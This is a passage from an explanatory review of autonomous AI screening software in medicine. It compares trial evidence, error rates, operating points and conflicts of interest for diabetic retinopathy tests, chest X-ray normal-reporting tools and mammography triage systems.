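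The agency also expected annual eye examinations to find the disease in some of the patients the test missed. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended examination schedule, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, which is the main reason for offering the test in a family doctor's office. A reassuring test result could make a patient less likely to book an eye examination.

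### EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR

Other companies have since brought similar systems to the American market by showing the FDA that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device.

Eyenuk's EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, reports on each eye separately and gives a second result for sight-threatening disease. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes it as a set of neural networks that take less than 60 seconds to analyse a patient's photographs. Its main trial enrolled 942 people, of whom 655 remained in the analysis for the FDA, according to Innolitics. Those excluded included 122 people from retina clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, who did not resemble the patients the test was meant for. Even so, 275 of the 655 came from general ophthalmology practices, where staff may take better photographs than staff in a family doctor's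 office.

Eyenuk later ran a revised version, EyeArt 2.2.0, on the photographs from that trial. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2023) published, the new version detected disease in 174 of 183 affected eyes and cleared 920 of 1,068 unaffected ones. These figures are hard to compare with IDx-DR's because they count eyes instead of people. EyeArt wrongly flagged 14% of unaffected eyes, and a clinic would normally refer a patient if either eye was positive. The share of people without the disease who were referred unnecessarily would be 14% if false alarms always affected both eyes, and about 26% if the two eyes' results were unrelated.

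AEYE Health's AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of it:

- AEYE-1 used a desktop camera at seven American sites and one in Israel. Its percentages correspond to 53 of 57 people with the disease detected and 370 of 405 without it cleared.
- AEYE-2 photographed 317 of the same participants with a handheld camera. Sensitivity was 92% and specificity 94%.
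- AEYE-3 tested the handheld camera on new participants at five American sites. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 89%.

The paper's total of more than 1,200 patients includes 317 people who took part twice and were counted each time, so there were fewer than 900 different people. In AEYE-3, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 80% to 97%, so the handheld version could be better or worse than IDx-DR at finding disease.

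iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared in July 2026, is the newest of the four. Its trial analysis included 871 people photographed with undilated pupils. The system detected the disease in 184 of the 215 people counted as having it, a sensitivity of 85.6%, and correctly gave negative results to 602 of the 656 without it. The 215 included people whose reference images the reading centre could not grade. Some of them may not have had the disease, so the true sensitivity could be higher or lower.

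| System | Analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Given a result | Wrong negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop camera | 819 people | 87.4% | 89.5% | 96.1% | 25 of 581 (4.3%) |
| EyeArt 2.2.0, desktop camera | 1,251 eyes | 95.1% | 86.1% | 99.1% of eyes | 9 of 929 eyes (1.0%) |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera (AEYE-1) | 462 people | 93.0% | 91.4% | 99.1% | 4 of 374 (1.1%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera (AEYE-3) | Up to 362 people | 93% | 89% | 99% | About 1% |
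| iPredict-DR, desktop camera | 871 people | 85.6% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 31 of 633 (4.9%) |

The last column exaggerates the differences between the systems because the disease was more common in some trials than in others. About 24% of the people analysed in the IDx-DR trial had it, compared with 12% in AEYE-1. If IDx-DR were equally accurate in a group with AEYE-1's disease rate, about 1.9% of its negative results would be wrong. That is still more than AEYE-DS's 1.1%, but AEYE-DS missed only four people, and a few more misses would have made the two rates equal.

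All of these trials depended on the companies that sell the systems. IDx funded its own trial, although an outside contractor kept the software locked and held the results. The EyeArt and iPredict-DR figures come from the makers' summaries in the FDA's files. AEYE Health's chief executive is the lead author of the AEYE-DS paper, and Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* repeats the company's claim of "best-in-class" performance. In each trial, outside graders set the reference standard without seeing the software's results, which is the strongest protection against bias.

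Handheld cameras cost less and take up less room than desktop models but can produce poorer pictures. Digital Diagnostics tested its handheld system, LumineticsGo, at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* notes that its camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina than the desktop version. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work for a competitor, cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% for the handheld system.

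### When the software cannot give a result

Ungradable images are common in people with cataracts because a clouded lens blurs the picture. Of the 73 people left out of the IDx-DR analysis, 48% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those included.

Ten of the 33 people whose images were inadequate had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic should not treat a missing result as a negative one. If it referred all 33, it would send 183 of the 208 people with that level of disease to a specialist, or 88%. If it referred none of them, the figure would fall to 83%.

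Using drops to widen the pupils greatly reduces the number of screenings that give no result. In the IDx-DR trial, 76.4% of the people who received a result did not need drops, and most of the rest succeeded on the first attempt after receiving them. Without drops, about 27% of the 852 people with a reference grading would have received no result, instead of 4%. For EyeArt 2.2.0, the share of eyes with a result rose from 88.4% without drops to 99.1% when operators used them as needed. In AEYE-1, about 88% of participants did not need drops.

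Whether the test is practical in a busy clinic can therefore depend on whether it needs drops. Primary care offices dilated pupils in the IDx-DR trial, so Dvey-Aharon and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that only eye care providers can do this, partly because the drops can be dangerous for some people at risk of glaucoma. But the company supplied the drops to the trial offices, and a clinic unwilling to use them would have to refer many more people without a test result.

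iPredict-DR's rate of 99.1% without drops looks impressive, but its calculation may flatter the software. If neither the reading centre nor the software could grade a person's images, the trial's rules removed that person from the analysis. In all, 886 people completed the trial and 863 received a result, according to the company's figures. That makes 97.4% if the 15 people missing from the analysis also received none. The accuracy figures also classify all 871 people as positive or negative, including the eight who supposedly had no result, and the company's summary does not explain how.

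A high share of patients with results can mean that the developer accepts blurrier pictures, in which the software may miss disease it would have seen in clear ones. The quality check is in effect a second operating point. A stricter setting reduces the risk of missed disease but sends more people to a specialist because the software gave them no result.

### Unnecessary referrals and evidence from ordinary screening

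Of the 238 people IDx-DR flagged in its trial, 65 (27%) had mild retinopathy or none. In AEYE-1, the figure was 40%, mainly because a smaller share of participants had more than mild retinopathy. At AEYE-1's disease rate, about 46% of IDx-DR's referrals would be unnecessary.

The FDA regarded these false alarms as a minor risk because people with diabetes should see an eye professional every year anyway. But many do not, and for them a false alarm means an extra appointment and perhaps some worry. It also uses a specialist's time, which may be scarce where the test is most useful.

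The trials give limited guidance on how often these problems occur in everyday practice. Their operators were recently trained and followed a fixed protocol, so a clinic with frequent staff changes might produce more ungradable images. American experience has also been limited. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, citing research from 2024, estimate that IDx-DR and EyeArt together account for less than 0.1% of the country's diabetic eye screening.

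Heydon and colleagues ran a much larger test of EyeArt in England, where a national programme invites people with diabetes for retinal photographs and trained graders read them. The test covered 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from the programme, according to a summary in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The software detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral, close to its sensitivity in the American trial. If the programme had closed every case the software marked negative without a grader reading the photographs, about 4 in every 100 people who needed a referral would not have received one.

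## Chest X-rays reported as normal by software

A chest X-ray shows the lungs, heart, ribs and spine, so a program that reports the image as normal has to rule out dozens of diseases and injuries, whereas each of the American eye tests looks for only one disease. Since 2022, ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has held a European certificate for reporting chest X-rays as normal.

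### How ChestLink closes a case

ChestLink uses ChestEye, an older Oxipit program that searches an X-ray for 75 abnormalities, including tuberculosis and oedema (excess fluid). *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains that if the search finds nothing, ChestLink reports the X-ray as normal, and otherwise it forwards the X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit says ChestLink does so at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality.

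Oxipit says it limits ChestLink to normal reports because radiologists often disagree about faint abnormalities and because the software has only the image, while radiologists also know the patient's history. The company therefore aims to have ChestLink report only X-rays that any radiologist would call normal.

A program that scores many abnormalities needs a rule for turning the scores into one decision. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes such a rule in an unnamed commercial program. The developer put 85 scores on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole X-ray. If that score falls below the operating point, the software can report the X-ray as normal.

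Few normal X-rays pass a test like this. Suppose a program had 75 detectors, and each independently raised a false alarm on 1% of normal X-rays. Only 47% would get past all 75 (0.99^75 ≈ 0.47). Real detectors probably raise many of their false alarms on the same images, so more would pass. But a developer who wants to catch faint disease may have to accept more false alarms from each detector.

Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink at a hospital in three stages:

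1. **Retrospective analysis.** The company runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, and estimates how many normal ones it could have closed.
2. **Supervised running.** The software drafts reports on new X-rays, and staff at the hospital and at Oxipit monitor them.
3. **Autonomous reporting.** The software issues final reports on high-confidence normals, and the hospital follows its activity through a dashboard and regular summaries.

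### Ten errors in 130 closed cases

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program on X-rays that four hospitals in the Copenhagen region had taken in January 2020. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the program as ChestLink. The 1,529 patients came from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics. Chest radiologists who did not know the software's results set the reference standard. Two read each X-ray, and a third settled disagreements.

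| | Abnormal X-ray | Normal X-ray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Reported as normal (closed case) | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28%. In practice it would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, 10 of them (7.7%) wrongly.

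In nine of the ten errors, the X-ray showed findings that the radiologists classed as unremarkable, such as an extra rib near the neck or slight wear in the spine. The tenth X-ray, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, showed very faint signs of pneumonia. A CT scan five hours later showed the affected areas, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). The hospital had also reported his X-ray as normal. So one of the 130 closed cases (0.8%) had an abnormality that the researchers considered critical.

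The hospitals' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays (779 of 1,078, after the researchers excluded inadequate reports). The gap between the reports and the software was smaller for critical abnormalities, where the reports identified 93.5% and the software 99.8%.

This comparison makes the software look better than it should. Radiologists may leave harmless findings out of a report on purpose, and the software reached its high sensitivity by sending 91% of the X-rays to a radiologist. A program that sent every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100% but save no work. Still, the software picked out normal X-rays far better than chance, since 130 X-rays chosen at random would have included about 94 abnormal ones.

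Oxipit (2025) advertises a sensitivity of 99.9%. The confidence interval in the Danish study was 98.3% to 99.6%, so the software did not reach that figure there, at least under the study's strict definition of abnormal.

### Healthier patients, fewer errors

Visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates tested software on a much healthier group, in which about 1.5% of the X-rays were abnormal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) included the results in their review of 11 studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The software's sensitivity was 96.2%, lower than ChestLink's in Copenhagen, but only 749 of the 936,252 X-rays it classed as normal were abnormal (0.08%).

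The same pattern appears in other studies in the review. The table uses the review's counts and lists the groups from sickest to healthiest.

| Where | Share of X-rays abnormal | Sensitivity | Share of all X-rays classed as normal | Errors among those classed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospital patients | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 61% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 299 of 5,989 (5.0%) |
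| Netherlands, hospital patients | 13% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 18 of 885 (2.0%) |
| South Korea, health screening | 11% | 97.2% | 42.9% | 18 of 2,526 (0.7%) |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 749 of 936,252 (0.08%) |
| India, general population | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 (0.10%) |

The software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of its normal results were correct.

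If ChestLink were as accurate among the visa applicants as it was in Copenhagen, about 0.05% of the cases it closed would be wrong, slightly less than with the visa centres' software. But it would close only 28% of the X-rays, while the visa centres' software closes 72%. That software saves much more work but misses a larger share of the abnormalities.

These figures are approximate because only two of the 11 studies, including the Danish one, published their full counts. Vasilev and colleagues worked out the rest from the published percentages. The definition of abnormal also differed between studies. The Danish radiologists included slight wear in the spine, which the visa centres presumably ignored, so part of the gap between 7.7% and 0.08% comes from the stricter Danish standard for a normal X-ray.

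### Which abnormalities the software misses

The Danish group then compared how serious the software's and radiologists' mistakes were. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covered 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. Under the reference standard, 1,231 of their X-rays were remarkable, meaning that they showed something more than a minor finding, and the other 730 were unremarkable.

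The researchers tried three operating points. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the percentages behind these counts.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed | Error rate among closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | About 1 | Under 1% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 | About 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 | About 25 | 6% |

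Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears another 165 X-rays and misses about 11 more abnormalities, or 15 X-rays cleared for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three more X-rays for each extra miss, so a hospital would gain little by going below 99%.

To compare how serious the mistakes were, the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 remarkable X-rays. One chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing which came from the software and which from the reports. A miss was critical if he would have telephoned the patient's doctor at once, checked that someone had already acted on the finding, or called for follow-up imaging in the report. It was clinically significant if he would have expected some action, and insignificant if he would only have mentioned the finding.

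The software made twice as many critical misses as the reports, 2.2% compared with 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. The rates of clinically significant misses were closer, at 4.1% and 3.6%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Plesner suggested that radiologists do better on serious disease because they interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's condition. Software therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to do no more harm. At the three cautious operating points, it made fewer critical misses than the reports.

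The software can miss a diagnosis that a radiologist would have made. In one study, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a patch of thickened tissue on the lining of the lung. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The software missed the tumour when set to 98% sensitivity but caught it at 99%.

Both Danish studies used old X-rays, and no patient's care depended on the software. Plesner recommended testing one of the operating points on new patients before hospitals adopt the method widely.

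### Birmingham and Oulu

Researchers in Birmingham compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing chest X-ray reports, which a language-processing program had first sorted into normal and abnormal. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink's confidence was high enough to close 9,821 cases, about 12% of the total. In 426 cases (4.3%), ChestLink classified an X-ray as normal when the clinician had reported an abnormality. Fifteen of these were clinically significant, or about 1 in 650 closed cases. The summary doesn't make clear whether the 9,821 include the 426, but the percentages barely change either way.

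The study is much larger than the Danish ones but has a weaker reference standard. Nobody read the X-rays again, so if ChestLink and the clinician both missed a disease, the study counted the result as correct. The pneumonia in Copenhagen was such a case. Oxipit's first stage has the same weakness because it relies on a hospital's old reports.

Researchers tested ChestLink on 10,000 primary care X-rays from Oulu, Finland. Oxipit (2022) announced that the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, with no critical misses. Primary care should suit the software better than a hospital, because more of the patients have normal X-rays.

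### Somerset and Calderdale

Two English hospital trusts put similar software into routine use. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, describe red dot, a program from Behold.ai. Somerset began using it in December 2022, and Calderdale and Huddersfield in March 2023, for chest X-rays that family doctors requested. The program averages the scores of several neural networks and returns a result in about seven seconds. Behold.ai chose a separate operating point for each trust, using about 1,000 of that trust's older X-rays.

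Over six weeks in 2023, the software processed 4,654 X-rays. For the analysis, the researchers adjusted the software's operating points so that it classed 20% of the X-rays at each trust as normal. The results therefore don't exactly match what happened in the clinics. Of the 930 X-rays classed as normal, 36 (3.9%) showed an abnormality.

Smith and colleagues call the software's normal reports autonomous and fully authorised, but Nash and colleagues say British law requires a human signature. A radiologist still audited every X-ray that the software reported as normal, on average within four hours.

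The audit made it possible to count the errors, but it was not a strong reference standard. Only one radiologist read each X-ray, presumably knowing that the software had classified it as normal, and one of the radiologists read 84% of them. Nobody audited the other 80% of X-rays, so the software's sensitivity is unknown. All five authors worked for Behold.ai or had stock or options in it.

The auditors judged none of the 36 errors clinically significant. However, the study's list of significant findings includes masses, collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs but not pneumonia, the one critical abnormality ChestLink missed in Copenhagen in 2023.

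### The Moscow programme

Software sorted 575,549 preventive chest examinations in Moscow and classed 315,491 of them (54.8%) as normal. The review by Vasilev and colleagues lists 290 errors among those normal results, or 0.09%, and describes the work as the only large study under real-world conditions.

It is unclear whether radiologists independently read all 315,491 examinations. If they read only some of them, or learned of errors when patients returned with symptoms, the count of 290 is a minimum.

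The figures for the remaining examinations are hard to believe. The review lists no false alarms, which would mean that all 260,058 people whose examinations the software did not clear had an abnormality. That would be 45% of a general population, yet the review gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as between 1% and 20%. The reviewers may have counted every examination that the software did not clear as abnormal. If so, the specificity of 100% is meaningless.

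Yuriy Vasilev, who works at a research centre of the Moscow Health Care Department, is the lead author of both the Moscow study and the review. The review rates the Moscow study at low risk of bias and the 2023 Danish study at high risk, and concludes that such software is ready for clinical practice. An independent group might have questioned the missing false alarms more closely.

The review's summary of how much work the software saves is also unreliable. For Moscow, the Emirates and most other places, it gives the share of *all* X-rays that the software cleared. For Copenhagen it gives the share of *normal* X-rays cleared, which was 28%, although the software cleared only 8.5% of all X-rays there. The review reports a "weighted average" of 42.3%, but this is the plain average of the listed percentages, in which a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by size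 would give about 77%, mostly because of the sets from the Emirates and India. Neither average would help a hospital predict how much work it would save, because that depends on how many of its patients are healthy and which operating point it chooses.

### What counts as normal

Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash and colleagues point out that an X-ray that is normal for an older patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. The software would also have to distinguish expected changes after an operation from complications.

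The definition of a normal X-ray can change the error rate more than the choice of software. In 2023 the Danish researchers counted every chronic change and anatomical variation as abnormal, but in 2024 they treated a predefined set of minor findings as unremarkable. A similar rule would eliminate nine of the ten errors from 2023 and lower the error rate among closed cases from 7.7% to 0.8%.

Smith and colleagues used a strict definition of normal that allowed little more than mild curvature of the spine in people over 35. Ten of the 36 errors they counted were long-standing bone changes, such as old rib fractures. Another nine were poor images, such as those that cut off part of the lungs, which counted as abnormal because nobody could be sure they were normal. The trusts told the researchers that many of the errors would not matter to a clinician. With a looser definition, the number of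 errors fell to 22, or 2.4% of the X-rays classed as normal.

A looser definition of "normal" saves more work because the software can report more X-rays on its own. But some minor findings matter in some patients, and software that has only the image cannot identify those cases. In the 2023 Danish study, ChestLink did not use a patient's earlier X-rays either, so it could not check whether a faint shadow was new.

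Some patients with a normal chest X-ray still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who knows the history can recommend the scan in the report. If the software issues the final report, the doctor who requested the X-ray has to think of the scan.

Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use such software, and want manufacturers to disclose the one they used in development. Until then, the published error rates of two products may be based on different definitions, which could mislead a buyer who compares them.

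### Where ChestLink runs today

Oxipit expected the first autonomous use of ChestLink in early 2023. No hospital appears to have published results from running it without a reader. At the sites that describe in detail how they use it, a radiologist still checks the reports.

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018. Oxipit's *Transforming Radiology Workflows* reports that the hospital tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays and found that it could clear 15% to 20% of them, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and a doctor spends three to four minutes on each. Leaving the cleared X-rays unread would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, but the hospital still has doctors read them because it understands the law to require a physician to validate each result. It is also considering whether radiographers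 or physician assistants could check the cleared X-rays, which would save radiologists' time but keep a human reader.

Vestre Viken, a hospital trust in Norway, began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink drafts reports for chest X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists review the drafts. The trust hopes to drop this review once it has enough evidence that doing so is safe. A hospital in Limassol, Cyprus, has bought a package from Oxipit that includes what the company calls "semi-autonomous reporting" under full clinical oversight.

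Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, is the place where ChestLink is most likely to be working without a reader. It uses the software in preventive check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, so that healthy people can go home quickly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Most people at such check-ups should have normal X-rays, which makes them a good group for automatic reporting. It is unclear whether a doctor still signs the reports there or at Unilabs, a European diagnostics company that has chosen ChestLink for its radiology services.

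Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and now owns ChestLink (Sectra, 2026). Sectra's *Q&A* (2026) about the purchase says the company wants autonomous reporting to become central to what it offers, and that its customer base will bring the software to more hospitals. The *Q&A* does not name a hospital that already uses ChestLink without a reader.

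## Mammograms closed without a radiologist

Breast screening is better suited to reporting without a radiologist than hospital chest X-rays are. The women have no symptoms, radiologists are looking for one disease, and Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, says about 97% of the mammograms are normal. In September 2026, Vara announced what it describes as the world's first certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it.

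### Double reading and three ways to cut it

Double reading is standard in Europe's organised screening programmes. In Germany, two radiologists independently judge two images of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooks, but the German programme still detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

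Software can reduce the reading in three ways:

1. It replaces one of the two radiologists, so every mammogram still has one human reader.
2. It scores every mammogram and sends those at low risk to one radiologist instead of two.
3. It reports the low-risk mammograms as normal, and no radiologist reads them.

A result is autonomous only if no radiologist reads the mammogram. The other two arrangements have stronger evidence. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, software and one radiologist together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. MASAI, another Swedish trial, used the program Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The same review reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the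 reading workload fell by 44%. In both trials, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could notice a cancer that the software had missed.

### What Vara's certificate covers

Vara's certificate, like ChestLink's, is CE Class IIb. It covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software may report on its own the mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the rest. Vara attributes the certificate partly to ATMON, a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if its results move outside set limits.

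The company already had a CE mark for software that acts as an independent second reader, so a programme might combine the two uses. If the software closed 60 of every 100 cases and acted as second reader for the other 40, radiologists would do 40 readings instead of 200, not counting consensus conferences.

Vara's announcements do not give the share of mammograms that the certified software would close or the share of cancers it would miss. An earlier test on old German mammograms gives a rough idea of how many it would close. The software could have classed 63% of one set as normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. When it also helped radiologists with the remaining mammograms, sensitivity was 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist working alone, and specificity was slightly higher.

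No national screening programme appears to have adopted reporting mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Vara named none when it announced the certificate, and its chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow". National guidelines would have to permit it first. Germany may be the most likely place for it to start, because much of its screening programme already uses Vara's software with radiologists reading the images. The share is more than 50% according to the company's press release and more than 60% according to Muff's post.

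### PRAIM tested software with radiologists still reading

Vara calls PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, an important part of the evidence for its certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how 119 radiologists at 12 sites used the software between July 2021 and February 2023. Stefan Bunk is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

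The software labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's viewer. A woman was counted in the software group if at least one of her two readers used it. The software also scored the control group's mammograms, so it is possible to check which of them it would have closed.

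| | Software group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women (adjusted) | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 (adjusted) | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Mammograms the software classed as normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers radiologists detected among them | 20 | 25 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Much of that difference comes from the adjustment, as the unadjusted rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists liked to read the "normal" cases in Vara's viewer and then switch to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

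PRAIM is only indirect evidence for closing cases without a radiologist, because radiologists could still read every mammogram the software labelled normal and recall the woman. In the software group, they recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer.

### The estimate for leaving them unread

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. They reclassified all these women as negative, so any cancer or recall among them no longer counted. Cancer detection in the software group was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

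Closing cases cannot raise detection, so the gain depends on the AI's help with the other mammograms. That help includes the safety net, which led radiologists to 204 cancers on mammograms they had first judged normal. A programme that closed cases without giving its radiologists this help would probably detect slightly fewer cancers than before.

Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the software had classed as normal, and 45 of them had cancer. Closing all these cases would have spared about 67 women a false alarm for each cancer missed. Fan and colleagues counted one missed cancer as equal to 162 false alarms, and under that weighting the harm would outweigh the benefit. However, the weighting reflects American practice, where radiologists recall more women.

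The estimate may also be too favourable to the software. Radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 4,300 of the "normal" mammograms in the control group, but in only 1 in 7,700 in the software group. The gap may be due to chance, since the numbers are small, or to the different mixes of radiologists in the two groups. It could also be due to automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label, and some may have overlooked cancers because they trusted the label. If so, careful readers would have found more than the 20 cancers these radiologists found.

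The estimate does not include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Finding them takes two to three years of follow-up, which Eisemann and colleagues had not completed.

### AITIC in Córdoba

A Spanish trial, AITIC, came closer to testing the policy itself. It covered 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between 2022 and January 2024. Transpara scored each mammogram, and under the AI strategy radiologists read only those that scored above 7, according to the trial's registration by the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba. Two radiologists read this higher-risk group with help from the software.

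Radiologists left the low-risk mammograms unread only within that strategy. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says on its page *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every mammogram also went through standard double reading. The trial could therefore compare two strategies on the same women without leaving any mammogram to the software alone.

| | Standard double reading | Low-risk mammograms unread |
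|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Reduction in radiologists' workload | None | 63.6% |

These figures come from Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. They work out to about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%.

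As in PRAIM, the extra cancers must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help. The software could have missed several cancers in the unread mammograms despite the overall gain of 31. The detection rate rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the AITIC researchers as saying that programmes would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before closing mammograms without a radiologist. A radiologist reading a mammogram can notice that part of the breast is outside the picture, so if nobody reads it, the problem has to be detected another way.

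### Danish and Swedish simulations

In *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) simulated the policy on old mammograms from 114,421 women in the Copenhagen region. The simulated programme closed mammograms with low AI scores, automatically recalled women with very high scores, and kept the original radiologists' decisions for the rest.

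The policy reduced the radiologists' workload by 62.6% and avoided a quarter of the false alarms. It detected 779 of 1,118 cancers, compared with 791 for the radiologists. If the automatic recalls found any cancers that the radiologists had missed, then closing cases lost more than 12. The policy also goes further than Vara's certificate, because the software decides some positive cases as well as negative ones.

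In a smaller Swedish simulation, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of Transpara on 9,581 mammograms from Malmö, which included 68 cancers that radiologists had detected. Closing the 19% of mammograms with the lowest scores would have missed none of these cancers, while closing the lowest-scoring 53% would have missed seven.

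Three of those seven were small, slow-growing tumours with an excellent prognosis. Another three were 20 mm across, including one of the most aggressive grade. A panel of radiologists who looked at the mammograms again could clearly see six of the seven cancers. Six of the women had dense breasts, in which white tissue can hide a tumour. Missing none of 68 cancers is only limited reassurance, because a program that misses 4% of cancers would get that result about one time in 16.

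In a Stockholm simulation from the same year, software could have closed more than 60% of cases without missing any cancer that radiologists had detected, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. The difference from Malmö may reflect the software, the sample or chance. Updates can also change performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that one update raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest risk score from 87.1% to 93.5%.

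### Why a missed cancer may take years to appear

If the software misses a cancer, the woman may feel a lump six months later or notice nothing until her next screening, which in Sweden is usually one and a half to two years away. A cancer diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one, is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards.

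Researchers therefore have to wait years to learn whether a new way of reading mammograms is safe. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers in groups of roughly 53,000 women each.

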